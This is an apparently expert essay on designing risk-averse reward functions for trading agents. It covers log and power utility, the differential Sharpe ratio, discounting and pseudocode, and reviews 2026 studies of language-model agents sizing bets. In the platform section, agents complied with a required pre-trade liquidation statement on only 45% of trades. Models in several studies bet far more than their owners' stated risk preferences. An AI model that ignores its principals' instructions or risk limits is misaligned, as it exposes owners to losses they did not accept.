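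Kolm and Ritter, in *Modern Perspectives on Reinforcement Learning in Finance*, use the same reward and argue for maximising its average per step instead of a discounted total. Over a long run, this average approaches the mean profit minus κ/2 times the variance, the quantity the investor wants to maximise. The method assumes that early decisions have only temporary effects. This is reasonable for percentage returns but false for dollar profits in a compounding account, where an early loss reduces the size of every later bet.

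### The differential Sharpe ratio

John Moody, Matthew Saffell and colleagues introduced a reward in 1998 for designers who want to maximise the Sharpe ratio. Because the ratio isn't a sum of amounts per step, they kept two running averages, A for returns and B for squared returns, and used the ratio computed from them. The differential Sharpe ratio is the rate at which the newest return r changes it:

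D = (B(r − A) − ½A(r² − B)) / (B − A²)^(3/2).

Filos expects this reward to lead to better strategies than log-returns, but prints a plus sign before the ½, where differentiating the ratio gives a minus sign. With the plus sign, an agent whose average return is positive would get a higher reward for larger swings in returns.

Collecting the terms that contain r shows what the reward asks for. Up to a constant and a positive scale, D equals

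r − (γ̂/2)r², with γ̂ = A/B.

This is the quadratic reward again, except that the risk aversion γ̂ comes from the agent's own recent results, not from the owner. For an agent that holds exposure L to the example asset, γ̂ settles at about 1.5/L. An agent holding 1 has a γ̂ of 1.5, for which the best exposure is 1, and an agent holding 3 has a γ̂ of 0.5, for which the best exposure is 3. Whatever exposure the agent holds is therefore the best one for its γ̂, as expected from a ratio that doesn't change with exposure.

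The problem gets worse after losses, because when the running average A is negative, so is γ̂, and large squared returns then increase the reward. If the averages cover about a year, the example asset's A is negative about 38% of the time. The agent then has an incentive to gamble after a bad year, when most owners would want it to be careful. A designer who uses this reward should fix the exposure or the volatility separately, and should include A and B in the state because the reward depends on them.

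Each reward is roughly proportional to the change in the running Sharpe ratio, so the total reward depends on the ratio at the end, much as utility increments add up to final utility. Once the averages have settled, a steady strategy gets a reward of about zero per step, whether its Sharpe ratio is 0.3 or 2. A designer therefore can't use the average reward per step to judge which of two trained agents is better.

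### What discounting does

Many learning algorithms multiply a reward t steps ahead by δ^t, with δ a little below 1, to keep the totals finite and the training stable. The rewards then no longer cancel neatly. For utility increments over T steps, the discounted total is

−U(W₀) + (1 − δ)[U(W₁) + δU(W₂) + … + δ^(T−2)U(W_(T−1))] + δ^(T−1)U(W_T).

The weights on the later utilities add up to one. If an owner has a 1 − δ chance of withdrawing the money after each step, and withdraws at the end if he has not already done so, the weight on each date's utility is the probability that he withdraws then. A discounted agent therefore acts for an owner who may withdraw at any time. With daily steps, he leaves the money with the agent for about 100 trading days on average at δ = 0.99 and about 1,000 at δ = 0.999.

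With power utility, including the logarithm, the best exposure doesn't depend on when the owner leaves, as long as returns are steady and trading is free. When trading is costly, the best exposure depends strongly on δ. Suppose a log-return agent starts in cash, pays 0.2% of the value of whatever it buys, and trades the example asset daily. Ignoring the cost of later adjustments, it buys an exposure of 1.49 at δ = 0.999, 1.37 at δ = 0.99 and only 0.24 at δ = 0.9. All three agents have the same γ. The last one buys so little because its expected horizon is too short to earn back the cost of a larger purchase, though its behavior could be mistaken for strong risk aversion.

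If the owner has a fixed end date and the algorithm still needs a discount, rewarding the agent with δU(W_{t+1}) − U(W_t) at each step makes the intermediate utilities cancel. The discounted total is then δ^T U(W_T) − U(W_0), which ranks strategies by final utility. With this reward, even a log-return agent needs to know its wealth.

Ritter's reward works well with discounting, because the discount shrinks each step's profit and penalty by the same factor. Kolm and Ritter still want the discount factor δ to be very close to 1, and Ritter's example uses 0.999. Discounting helps with the differential Sharpe ratio, because it makes the agent's score a weighted average of the running ratio over the whole run, instead of a score that depends on the ratio at the final date.

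Discounting distorts only the entropic criterion. If the designer discounts the log-returns and then applies the exponential to their total, a return t steps ahead has weight δ^t in the average but δ^(2t) in the variance. The agent's relative risk aversion for a bet t steps ahead becomes 1 + θδ^t. At γ = 3 and a daily δ of 0.99, it falls to 1.73 after 100 trading days and 1.16 after a year. The planned exposure to the example asset therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.87 and then to 1.29, even though neither the owner nor the market has changed.

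In practice, algorithms tend to put the discount inside the Bellman equation, as

V(s) = −(1/θ) ln E[e^(−θ(x + δV(s′)))].

Udovichenko and colleagues describe an algorithm that reaches this form by treating the average of a power as the power of the average, which isn't exact when δ is below 1. The resulting objective deducts more for risk than the discounted total does, nearly twice as much at δ = 0.99 over a long run. But it applies the same γ to every bet on the day the agent makes it, so it is the better objective for most owners.

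### Recursive utility

That equation is an example of recursive utility, which defines the value of a position today from what the investor receives today and the certainty equivalent of its value tomorrow. The economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin published the best-known version in 1989. In one simple case of it,

ln V = (1 − δ) ln C + δ ln CE(V′),

where C is the money the investor spends this period, V′ is next period's value, and CE is the certainty equivalent under power utility with risk aversion γ.

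Power utility uses a single γ for both the dislike of risk and the willingness to move spending between years. Recursive utility separates the two. In the formula above, γ can take any value, while preferences over the timing of spending stay logarithmic. A charity, for example, might accept an uneven budget over the years and still dislike gambling with its endowment.

If the owner withdraws no money until the end, the recursive utility formula reduces to the certainty equivalent of final wealth, and the agent bets as it would under power utility. Recursive utility is therefore worth using only for an agent that makes payments along the way. The value under recursive utility is a series of nested certainty equivalents, which no sum of ordinary rewards reproduces, so the agent has to learn it through a modified update, such as the Itakura–Saito rule.

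### A correct version in pseudocode

For most designers, the easiest version to get right is to reward the agent with the change in utility at each step and include wealth in its state, since this works with ordinary learning algorithms. The pseudocode below handles one risky asset for any γ of 1 or more, with returns measured in excess of cash.

```
U(W) = ln(W)                            if γ = 1
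U(W) = (W^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ)          otherwise

for each training run:
    W = 1                               # wealth, as a multiple of the start
    h = 0                               # asset held, as a multiple of wealth
    for t = 1 to T:
        state  = (market data, W, h, T − t)
        L      = exposure the agent chooses, within the cap
        r      = the asset's simple return over the step
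        K      = 1 + L × r − cost_rate × |L − h|
        reward = U(W × K) − U(W)
        h      = L × (1 + r) / K
        W      = W × K

train with discount factor δ = 1
```

The line that updates h follows Gelissen and Yuan, who charge trading costs on the difference between the new position and the old one after prices have moved. If an agent with wealth of 1 holds 1.5 of an asset that rises 10%, its holding grows to 1.65 and its wealth to 1.15. Its exposure falls to 1.43 times its wealth, so it must buy more to return to 1.5. Filos's formula calculates the cost from the difference between the exposures chosen in successive steps, so the cost of that purchase would be zero.

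The cap has to keep K above zero for every return that could occur. Gelissen and Yuan allow their agent to take only positions that keep the growth factor at or above a positive floor. In a one-day fall of 23%, like the one in October 1987, an exposure of 4 leaves the agent with 8% of its money and an exposure of 5 leaves it in debt.

Some programmers avoid the resulting error message by replacing small values of K with a minimum such as 0.01. This makes the penalty for ruin finite, so a log-return agent will sometimes risk ruin. On the coin that wins 99% of the time, the Kelly stake of 98% has an average log-return of 63.7%. With the minimum in place, staking everything scores 64.0%, so the agent learns to stake everything, which will eventually bankrupt it.

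Two checks catch most mistakes before any training. First, the rewards in a run must add up to U(W), where W is final wealth, since U(1) is zero. Second, with costs set to zero, the designer can run fixed exposures through many simulated years of the example asset, with daily steps. The average total reward should peak at an exposure near 1.5 for γ = 1 and near 0.5 for γ = 3. If it keeps rising with exposure at γ = 1, the code is multiplying positions by log-returns.

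## Testing whether risk-averse rewards change what trained agents do

Even with a correctly coded reward, training may not lead an agent to the bet that scores highest. If training succeeds, the formulas predict that raising γ from 1 to 3 should cut the agent's exposure and volatility to a third and leave its Sharpe ratio unchanged. An agent that must stay fully invested can't reduce its exposure, so it should move towards less volatile assets and spread its money more widely.

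Most experiments compare returns and Sharpe ratios over a single stretch of market history, which is weak evidence of a reward's effect. A Sharpe ratio measured over one year has a standard error of about 1, so one agent can look much better than another because the assets it happened to hold did well. A risk-averse reward should change position sizes and volatility, which are also easier to measure.

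### Recursive utility on Korean funds

Chang (2026), in *Portfolio Optimization Under Recursive Utility via Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to divide money among 110 exchange-traded funds listed in South Korea. Chang split the daily price history into training and test periods in ten ways and trained each agent once per split, without trading costs. The main comparison was between two agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm. One maximised recursive utility with γ = 5, while the baseline agent's reward was the portfolio's simple return, discounted by 0.99 a day. The baseline objective has a γ of about zero, so the experiment can't show whether recursive utility improves on log-returns.

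| Agent | Sharpe ratio | Worst drawdown | Return | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, discounted returns | 1.22 | 12.3% | −6.5% | 23.4% |
| PPO, variance penalty | 1.43 | 13.7% | −3.7% | 24.3% |
| PPO, recursive utility | 2.07 | 10.4% | 8.2% | 25.1% |
| Random trading, discounted returns | 2.28 | 6.7% | −0.1% | 14.4% |
| Random trading, variance penalty | 2.66 | 6.7% | 1.7% | 15.0% |

The agents could not hold cash, borrow or sell short, so they could only reduce risk by choosing a less volatile mix of funds. Such mixes were available, since random trading had a volatility of about 15%. The recursive-utility agent had a volatility of 25%, slightly more than the agent with no risk aversion. Its drawdowns were shallower and its returns higher, but a γ of 5 should also have led it to choose a less volatile portfolio, and it did not.

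The two random agents show how much of the difference could be luck. They ignore their rewards, yet their Sharpe ratios differ by 0.38. Both beat the recursive-utility agent, as did an equal-weight portfolio of all the funds. Each PPO agent's Sharpe ratio also varied by about 1 from one data split to another. The test periods probably overlap, which would mean the ten results are not independent. Chang advises caution for similar reasons.

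Another test raises doubts about whether γ mattered. The method estimates the certainty equivalent of next period's value from K sampled outcomes. With K = 1, the estimate is just the one sampled value, so γ has no effect on it. Chang tried five values of K, each with four lengths of training window. Averaged over the windows, the Sharpe ratio was highest at K = 1 (2.43) and was only 0.46 at K = 10, the setting in the main experiment.

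### A sweep of risk aversion on American shares

In *Beyond Expectation*, Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026) varied the degree of risk aversion. Their agents traded shares in ten large American companies and a stand-in for the rest of the market. They trained on prices from 2013 to 2019, used 2020 to choose among settings, and tested on 2021 to 2023. The agents could sell short and had no position limits. The reward was the daily log-return of the whole portfolio, with exponential utility applied to the total of these daily rewards. Their coefficient β corresponds to γ = 1 − β, so β = 0 is the plain log-return objective.

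In the table, gross exposure is the sum of long and short positions as a multiple of wealth.

| β | Equivalent γ | Gross exposure | Return, 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 1.10 | 1.1 | +46% |
| −0.05 | 1.05 | 1.9 | +24% |
| −0.01 | 1.01 | 1.4 | +22% |
| 0 | 1 | 8.8 | −90% |
| +0.01 | 0.99 | 2.4 | −85% |
| +0.05 | 0.95 | 16 | −75% |
| +0.10 | 0.90 | 17 | −50% |

Jonnalagadda and colleagues conclude that risk aversion keeps borrowing under control, because all three risk-averse agents made money and the others lost most of theirs. But their sweep covers only γ from 0.9 to 1.1. Between the two ends of that range, Merton's formula predicts a difference of about 22% in position size, but the actual positions differed by a factor of about 15. Exposure also moved erratically. Changing γ by 0.01 raised it from 1.4 to 8.8, and changing γ by another 0.01 in the same direction cut it to 2.4.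 The risk-averse agents' largest single holding did grow as γ fell, from 27% to 35% to 43% of wealth, but by far more than the formula predicts.

Even when β is zero, the log-return of a whole portfolio includes the volatility drag, which limits the bet to the Kelly exposure. Their explanation, that nothing limits borrowing in that case, would be true if the reward were the simple return.

The training method is a more likely cause. It applies the certainty equivalent only to the value of the next state and adds today's reward outside it. A trader too small to move prices takes all its risk in today's return, so the certainty equivalent leaves that risk out. Jonnalagadda and colleagues show that, when the method's model of the market is accurate, it learns the plain average of β times the reward, minus a term for how unpredictable the next state is. If the state contains only market data,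 the agent's trades don't affect that term, and every β should lead to the same Kelly bet. The method then divides its estimates by β, which magnifies errors a hundredfold at β = ±0.01. For β = 0, it uses a simpler update without the extra term.

Estimation error could explain much of the log-return agent's 90% loss. The agent chose ten weights freely and had seven years of training data. By Kan and Zhou's formula, estimation error in that case reduces growth by 10/14, or 71 percentage points a year. The agent lost 77% a year in log terms, so an agent that found the Kelly bet for its training data could have lost most of its money in the same way.

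Other results in the experiment are also hard to trust. The portfolio tables don't show the spread between training runs. The agent with β = −0.1 gained 46% but has a reported Sharpe ratio of −0.86 over the same three years, which is impossible if cash earns nothing, as the paper assumes. A comparison algorithm, which distorts the probabilities of good and bad outcomes, took more risk in its pessimistic setting (gross exposure of 2.5 and a drawdown of 42%) than in its optimistic one (1.6 and 31%).

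### Comparisons that include a log-return reward

Liu and Yang trained their stock-picking agent with three rewards: the log-return, the differential Sharpe ratio, and a similar measure that counts only losses as risk. The agent held shares in the 200 largest American companies, and each year they retrained it on the previous ten years and tested it on the next one, from 2000 to 2020. They compared the rewards using both PPO and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG).

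| Reward | Return, PPO | Sharpe ratio, PPO | Return, DDPG | Sharpe ratio, DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-return | 24.6% | 0.94 | 6.3% | 0.42 |
| Differential Sharpe ratio | 6.3% | 0.41 | −0.9% | 0.03 |
| Downside measure | 22.6% | 0.85 | 8.2% | 0.62 |

Under DDPG, the downside measure beat log-return on return, Sharpe ratio and drawdown-adjusted return, although Liu and Yang write that log-return is consistently the best reward. Changing the algorithm cut the log-return agent's Sharpe ratio by more than half, a much larger effect than switching from log-returns to the downside measure. The differential Sharpe ratio was designed to improve the Sharpe ratio, but it produced the lowest Sharpe ratios under both algorithms.

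The experiment could not have shown whether the rewards change how much the agent bets, because it fixed both long and short positions at 100% of wealth. Dividing return by Sharpe ratio roughly estimates volatility. By that estimate, the differential-Sharpe agent trained with PPO had about 60% of the log-return agent's volatility, and the downside agent had about the same. Liu and Yang averaged the portfolios of five training runs into one, which probably improved the results but hid how much they varied between runs.

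In the bachelor's thesis *The use of Reinforcement Learning in Algorithmic Trading*, Bertašius (2025) compared rewards for an agent that traded the euro against the dollar at 15-minute intervals. The prices ran from January 2022 to May 2025, with the last 30% kept for testing. Bertašius trained the agent five times with each reward, using a different random seed each time to set its starting weights and its random choices during training.

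Three of the rewards were the change in the account's value, measured in money, in per cent and in logarithms. Over 15 minutes these are almost the same reward in different units, because the volatility drag on a currency is tiny and the account never grew by much. They should all lead to the same bets, but the agent learned smoothly with the money reward and erratically at first with the other two. On a $10,000 account, the money reward is about 10,000 times larger than the percentage reward, and learning algorithms are sensitive to the size of their rewards. A designer who replaces a profit reward with a log-return should rescale it before comparing the two.

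The money reward gave a Sharpe ratio of 1.14 and a return of 9.3%. The best-behaved of the risk-adjusted rewards, based on the Sortino ratio (average return divided by the volatility of losses), gave 0.30 and 2.2%. The Sortino reward also gave a deeper drawdown, about 10% of the starting account against 7.6%. These figures overstate both agents' performance, because Bertašius tested the version saved after each of 50 training rounds and analysed the best one.

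The risk-adjusted reward barely changed how much risk the agent took. The test lasted about a year, so dividing return by Sharpe ratio gives a volatility of about 8% for the money reward and 7% for the Sortino reward. Exposure was capped at 1, and for an agent with a Sharpe ratio of 1.14 and a volatility of 8%, the best exposure is above that cap whenever risk aversion γ is below 1.14/0.08, or about 14. So even a perfectly trained agent would have taken the same position at γ = 1 and γ = 10.

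### Markets where the right bet is known

In a simulated market, the designer sets the expected return and volatility, so Merton's formula gives the right exposure and the agent's error can be measured directly.

In *Data-Driven Merton's Strategies via Policy Randomization*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2023) built a learning method for an investor with power utility. The agent is given γ and can observe volatility, but isn't given expected returns. During training it draws its exposure at random from a normal distribution, which it adjusts based on the results. Dai and colleagues prove that the average of the best distribution is the bet that solves Merton's problem, and that the method converges to that bet when expected return and volatility are constant. In simulations with changing volatility, their agents did better than the usual method of estimating a market model and computing the best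 bet from it. Small estimation errors can make the usual method produce absurd bets, whereas their agent searches only among reasonable ones.

*Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Time and State* (2026) reports a similar success with one risky asset. The agent did not know the asset's expected return, its volatility or the interest rate, but its position closely followed the known optimum throughout the investment period. *Optimal-PhiBE* (2025) tested two learning methods in three markets where the best exposures were 1.5, 0.89 and 1.0, after accounting for a borrowing rate higher than the rate earned on cash. Both methods estimated the value of the best strategy with small errors after ten rounds. This is a weaker test than measuring exposure because value changes little near the best bet. For example, an agent that bets 20% too much still gets 96% of the maximum benefit.

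General-purpose algorithms do less well with many assets. In *Breaking the Dimensional Barrier*, Huh and Koo (2026) trained agents with power utility in simulated markets where expected returns are drawn at the start of each run, stay fixed, and are never revealed to the agent. In the simplest cases, a formula gives the best rule, but PPO stayed far from it. Huh and Koo's own method first improves the agent by computing exactly how each trade affects final utility in the simulator, then corrects the agent's positions using the mathematical condition that an optimal rule must satisfy. This method recovered the known answers, including smaller bets when estimates are uncertain and a further adjustment for long horizons.

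Chang and Liu and Yang both used PPO. If PPO can miss the right portfolio even in a simulator with unlimited data, an agent's failure to respond to γ on a few years of real prices may be due to the algorithm rather than the reward.

Such agents struggle because the objective is almost flat around its peak. For an owner with γ = 3, an exposure of 0.6 to the example asset is worth only 0.06 points a year less than the best exposure, 0.5. If two agents hold these exposures and trade on the same prices, the gap between their yearly results has a volatility of 2%, so detecting the 0.06-point difference with confidence would take more than 4,000 years of returns. A simulator can supply that much data, but no market has that long a history.

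Randomness in the agent's own actions also moves its bets away from the optimum. *Optimal portfolio and consumption under no-shorting constraints* (2026) proves a limit on the average distance from Merton's bet for logarithmic utility. Cutting the parameter that controls the randomness to a quarter halves this limit. The effect is modest for the example asset, where an exposure that varies randomly around 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5 lowers growth by half a percentage point a year. A designer should still turn the randomness off before measuring what an agent has learned.

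### How to judge a trained agent

The designer should first train the agent on simulated prices for the example asset, with the same algorithm, network and cap as the real agent. The table shows what to expect at four values of γ.

| γ in the reward | Exposure | Volatility | Chance of falling 30% below starting wealth within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 30% | 58% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 15% | 24% |
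| 3 | 0.5 | 10% | 9% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 6% | 1% |

If the agent holds an exposure of 1.2 at every value of the risk-aversion coefficient γ, it hasn't learned the objective, even if its returns are good. An agent that passes this test with one asset may still fail with ten, so the designer should repeat it with several assets.

The next check is to calculate the γ that the agent's bets imply. Merton's formula rearranges to

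implied γ = m/(Lσ²),

which equals the agent's Sharpe ratio divided by the volatility of its portfolio. An agent that holds an exposure of 1 to the example asset has an implied γ of 1.5. If its reward specifies γ = 3, it bets twice as much as its owner wants.

Estimating the implied γ works well in a simulator, where the edge m is known. On real prices, the error in estimating m makes the implied γ almost useless for a single asset, even with ten years of data. A more reliable test is to train the same agent at γ = 1, 2 and 4. Its exposure should halve at each step, because m cancels out of the ratio. The designer should keep the data, reward scale and random seeds the same, so that any difference in exposure comes from the reward.

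Position caps can distort both calculations, so the designer should record how often the agent is at its limit. An agent that is always at a cap of 1 has an implied γ of 1.5 on the example asset, but its true γ could be anything from 0 to 1.5. Raising the cap in the simulator shows whether the agent would bet more. A high borrowing rate can also make an exposure of exactly 1 the right bet, even without a cap.

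Drawdowns give an independent check on position size. If an owner asked for γ = 3 and 30% of the agent's ten-year simulated runs fall 30% below their starting wealth, the agent is behaving more like γ = 2, or its exposure varies widely. One real drawdown is much weaker evidence, but a 50% fall from starting wealth in the first years should worry that owner, because an agent with γ = 3 has only a 3% chance of ever losing that much.

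Differences between training runs can be as large as differences between rewards. *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* (2026) trained 21 copies of one PPO-based agent that differed only in their random seeds. Their returns averaged 195% with a spread of 45 percentage points. With that much variation, a designer would need about 80 copies per reward to have a good chance of detecting a 20-point difference in return. Sharpe ratios varied less, averaging 0.92 with a spread of 0.10, and exposures are likely to vary even less if training works.

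To reduce the effect of market luck, the designer needs several test periods that don't overlap, ideally some with a crash, and should report the result for each. Adding seeds doesn't reduce this effect, because every copy trades on the same prices. Every comparison should also include random and equal-weight portfolios, since comparing against them showed that Chang's best PPO agent had not learned to beat a strategy that needs no training.

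Comparing what agents do every day or month also helps. Gelissen and Yuan trained agents on historical prices alone and on a mixture of historical and simulated prices. Growth was similar, but the mixture reduced turnover, the amount the agents traded each month, by 41.5%. Turnover depends much less than return on which assets did well, so a difference of that size is more likely to recur in another period than a similar difference in return.

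## Checking how language-model agents size their bets

The agents in the last section learned from numerical rewards. A designer who uses a language model usually writes the objective into its instructions instead, and the model may or may not base its stakes on that objective. To check, the designer can compare the model's stakes with those the objective implies.

### A football season scored by log wealth

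In Grady and colleagues' benchmark, an agent receives a bankroll and is told to make it grow as fast as possible over the long term by betting on the 2023–24 English Premier League season. It has decades of match results and player statistics, and it writes its own forecasting programs. On each of 120 matchdays it bets at real bookmakers' odds, then sees the results. The reward is the log return, or change in log wealth, and it serves only as a score because the models were not trained on it.

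In April 2026 Grady and colleagues published results for five models that each played the season five times. In the table, log loss measures forecasting error, and a positive gap means the model's probabilities were worse than the bookmakers' on the bets it placed.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Bets per season | Log loss above the market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 115 | 0.016 |
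| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 202 | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 221 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 360 | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 178 | 0.080 |

Only three of the 25 runs made money, and six ended with nothing. The runs used leading models from early 2026, and newer models may score differently.

The agents often chose stakes that had little to do with the objective. Nearly every model discussed Kelly betting in its reasoning, but in nine runs the agent used neither Kelly nor any other principled rule to size its bets. In seven runs the agent wrote code for the Kelly stake and never called it. One Kimi K2.5 agent wrote a correct function for quarter Kelly but never ran it because it kept formatting its commands wrongly. Its season ended when it accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on a match between Burnley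 and Luton. GPT-5.4 discussed Kelly at length and then used a simpler schedule of stakes. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception and consistently staked a fraction of Kelly.

The six bankruptcies show that those agents weren't maximising expected log wealth, because an agent that does so never stakes everything on an uncertain result. Under the benchmark's reward, one bankruptcy in five runs makes a model's average score minus infinity. The published averages use simple returns instead, so a bankrupt run counts as a 100% loss, which a good run can partly offset.

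### What caused the losses

Grady and colleagues blame the losses mainly on the forecasts, and say that poor staking often made them worse. The log-loss gap supports the claim about forecasts. By the formula for growth in terms of beliefs, the gap is the log wealth that a full-Kelly bettor loses per bet when the odds include no margin. For GPT-5.4, a gap of 0.016 over 115 bets adds up to 1.84, a loss of about 84% of wealth. The model lost only 7.9% on average because it staked far less than full Kelly.

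The odds included a margin of about 5.3%, so a bettor who picked at random would lose about 5p for every pound staked. Suppose the two outcomes of a bet are equally likely, a winning £1 bet earns a 90p profit after the margin, and the agent estimates its chance of winning at 56%. The Kelly stake for that estimate is 7% of the bankroll. After 100 such bets, a full-Kelly bettor has typically lost 44% of the bankroll and a quarter-Kelly bettor 10%.

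These results therefore don't show that maximising log wealth is harmful. A Kelly bettor who knows he has no edge stakes nothing. The benchmark requires at least one bet per matchday, but the bet can be as small as a penny, and 120 penny bets could cost at most £1.20 of the original £220 bankroll (about half a per cent). Grady and colleagues rescale the bankroll to £100,000 in their results. On average, every model lost much more than half a per cent. One GPT-5.4 agent concluded from its results that it couldn't beat the market and made penny bets for the rest of the season, as a Kelly bettor would.

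A profit was possible with the same data, though probably a small one. A person with two years' experience working with football models spent a week building one and finished 5.1% ahead after 39 bets. Based on that model's probabilities, a season of such bets would lose money 38% of the time, so one good season is weak evidence of an edge.

### People and language models on the same coin

The football benchmark tests forecasting and staking together. The 60% coin tests only staking, because the player knows the odds. When Haghani and Dewey had 61 people bet on it, 18 staked their whole account on a single flip at least once. That bet carries a 40% chance of ruin on heads and 60% on tails, and some of them chose tails. Two thirds of the players bet on tails at some point, and 29 did so more than five times. In interviews afterwards, quite a few said the best approach was to raise the stake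 after a loss.

The players went bust because their stakes were erratic. Their average stake was 15% of the account, below the Kelly stake of 20%, so the average alone would have made them look cautious. A player who stakes 14% on 99 flips and everything on one flip has an average stake of 14.9%. An audit of an agent's bets should therefore check the largest stake as well as the average, since the final Burnley bet would barely have moved the average for Kimi K2.5's season.

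Only five of the 61 players had heard of the Kelly criterion, and two of those five only doubled their money or broke even. Language models have all been trained on text about it. In *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?*, Bell, Haghani and White (2026) asked four models to play the coin game, and all four gave excellent answers based on Kelly.

The models then played a game with real market history. On each of 15 trading days between 2008 and 2022, a model read the next day's front page of the Wall Street Journal, with any mention of market moves blacked out. It could then bet, with or without borrowed money, on US shares and 30-year Treasury bonds to rise or fall. Bell and colleagues told the models to play as a typical wealthy, middle-aged American with all their financial wealth at stake and a pension that covered basic needs. They put such an investor's γ between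 2 and 4.

The models bet far more than that. On average they held between 7 and 12 times their wealth in shares, long or short. At 12 times wealth, an 8.3% move in the wrong direction loses everything, and US shares have moved by more than 9% on seven days since 2000.

The implied γ, the Sharpe ratio divided by volatility, makes the comparison more exact. The next table shows its values, calculated from the daily results. The middle column covers stronger versions of the models with more time to reason, and the last covers models that had first read *The Missing Billionaires*, the researchers' book on bet sizing.

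| Model | Implied γ, basic version | Implied γ, high reasoning | Implied γ, after reading the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.9 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| ChatGPT | 1.1 | 1.3 | 7.8 |
| Grok | 0.3 | – | 2.2 |
| Gemini | below 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

The basic versions of Claude and ChatGPT bet about as much as a log-return agent would, although their instructions described someone more cautious. Grok bet about three times its Kelly exposure. Grok and Gemini had positive average daily returns but still lost money, because volatility drag exceeded that average. Bell and colleagues calculate that Grok would have finished with $1.27 million instead of $968,000 if it had cut every bet by 60%.

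These γ values are rough because they use the Sharpe ratio each model achieved, which it couldn't have known beforehand, and 15 days are too few to measure a Sharpe ratio well. Volatility is more reliable. After the book, ChatGPT's daily volatility fell from 27% to 4% and Claude's from 20% to 5%, while their success in guessing the market's direction hardly changed. So text can change how much a model bets. But both models became more cautious than their instructions called for. ChatGPT had been too bold before the book, while Claude's implied γ of 2.6 had already suited its instructions.

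Bell and colleagues suggest that the models failed to see that the coin game and the market game pose the same problem. The market game is also harder because the model has to estimate its own edge, which the coin game states. A model can know the formula and still use a far too optimistic estimate. Even so, Bell and colleagues doubt that any reasonable estimate would have justified the bets.

### Leverage on a trading platform

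*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two large groups of agents that ordinary users set up. In the first, a contest in February and March 2026, 3,505 agents traded cryptocurrency tokens for 21 days with their owners' money. Agents in the second, which began in June 2026, trade perpetual futures, which are contracts with no expiry date that let a trader bet on a price with borrowed money.

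Barton and colleagues work for DX Research Group, which runs both platforms. Most accounts in the second group hold pretend money and trade at live prices. The simulated exchange charges no funding costs, fills every order at the quoted price and closes losing positions about twice as late as the real exchange would. Nearly all the active agents run on one model, qwen3.7-plus, so the record mostly reflects that model and the software around it.

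An agent chooses a leverage for each position. At a leverage of 5, it deposits a fifth of the position's value, and the exchange liquidates the position (closes it and keeps the deposit) if the price moves about 20% the wrong way. The position's exposure is below 5 because the deposit is only part of the account. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six bands by the volatility of the asset over the previous 24 hours.

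| Volatility band | Hourly volatility | Median leverage | Median position | Liquidated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (calmest) | 0.31% | 5 | $3,500 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.49% | 5 | $4,000 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.70% | 5 | $5,000 | 4.6% |
| 4 | 0.94% | 5 | $5,140 | 3.9% |
| 5 | 1.22% | 5 | $5,405 | 3.6% |
| 6 (wildest) | 1.75% | 5 | $5,000 | 4.3% |

Median leverage was 5 in every band, although volatility was 5.7 times higher in the wildest band than in the calmest. By Merton's formula, exposure should fall in proportion to the variance if expected returns are the same, a 32-fold cut. If the Sharpe ratio is the same, exposure should fall 5.7-fold, from $3,500 to about $600. The agents' positions grew instead, and the typical hourly swing in a position's value rose from about $11 in the calmest band to $88 in the wildest.

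The liquidation rate rose from 0.7% to 4.3%, though it was highest in the third band. Part of the rise comes from a few high-risk configurations. Agents that followed price trends and traded as often as their settings allowed held 11% of the positions but had 62% of the liquidations. Trend-following agents that traded less often had no liquidations in 411 positions.

User settings explain the agents' leverage better than market conditions do. Each user sets a risk slider from 1 to 5, and each step up adds 0.425 to the average leverage, or about 1.7 over the whole range. If users name a leverage in their written instructions, the agent follows it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84. The agents hardly responded to volatility, which they would have had to turn into a number themselves.

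Barton and colleagues required the agents to state how far the price was from liquidation before each trade. The requirement did not make the agents bet less. They complied on 45% of trades and chose the same leverage whether or not they complied. Positions for which they stated the distance were liquidated more often, 5.8% of the time against 1.2%. Barton and colleagues think this is because agents state the distance mostly when they are trading aggressively, not because stating it makes a trade more dangerous.

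Whether written instructions take priority over slider settings also depends on the platform. In the first group, the sliders overrode what users wrote. In the second, agents traded far more often than the frequency slider allowed when users' written instructions encouraged it. A designer who gives an agent both a risk setting and a written objective has to decide which takes priority, then check that the agent behaves accordingly.

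None of this shows what a log-return objective does, because users chose the strategies and the agents had no edge, which makes the Kelly and Merton exposures zero in every band. Scaling positions to volatility would have reduced the losses but not turned them into profits.

### Why contests ranked by final return reward variance

Many people compare trading models by their final balance. Barton and colleagues mention Alpha Arena, a public contest in which six models each traded $10,000 of real money. Ranking by final return gives an agent trying to win a reason to bet more than the Kelly fraction.

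Suppose ten agents trade for a year, each on its own independent copy of the example asset, which has a 6% expected return and 20% volatility. Nine of them hold an exposure of 1. The table shows how the tenth agent's exposure affects its chance of finishing first.

| Exposure of the tenth agent | Growth above cash | Chance of finishing first | Chance of losing half or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 10% | 0.01% |
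| 1.5 (Kelly) | 4.5% | 18% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 4% | 24% | 3% |
| 3 | 0% | 29% | 12% |
| 4 | −8% | 30% | 22% |

An agent that only wants to win does best with an exposure of 4, although its wealth typically shrinks by 8% over the year. Finishing last is no worse for it than finishing second, so it benefits from a greater chance of a very large return even if a very large loss also becomes more likely. Once its rivals reason the same way, they raise their exposures too, and each agent has to take on even more to stand out.

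If all ten agents trade the same asset, one that holds only slightly more of it than the other nine finishes first about 54% of the time. An agent whose exposure lies between those of two rivals almost never wins, whatever its owner's γ.

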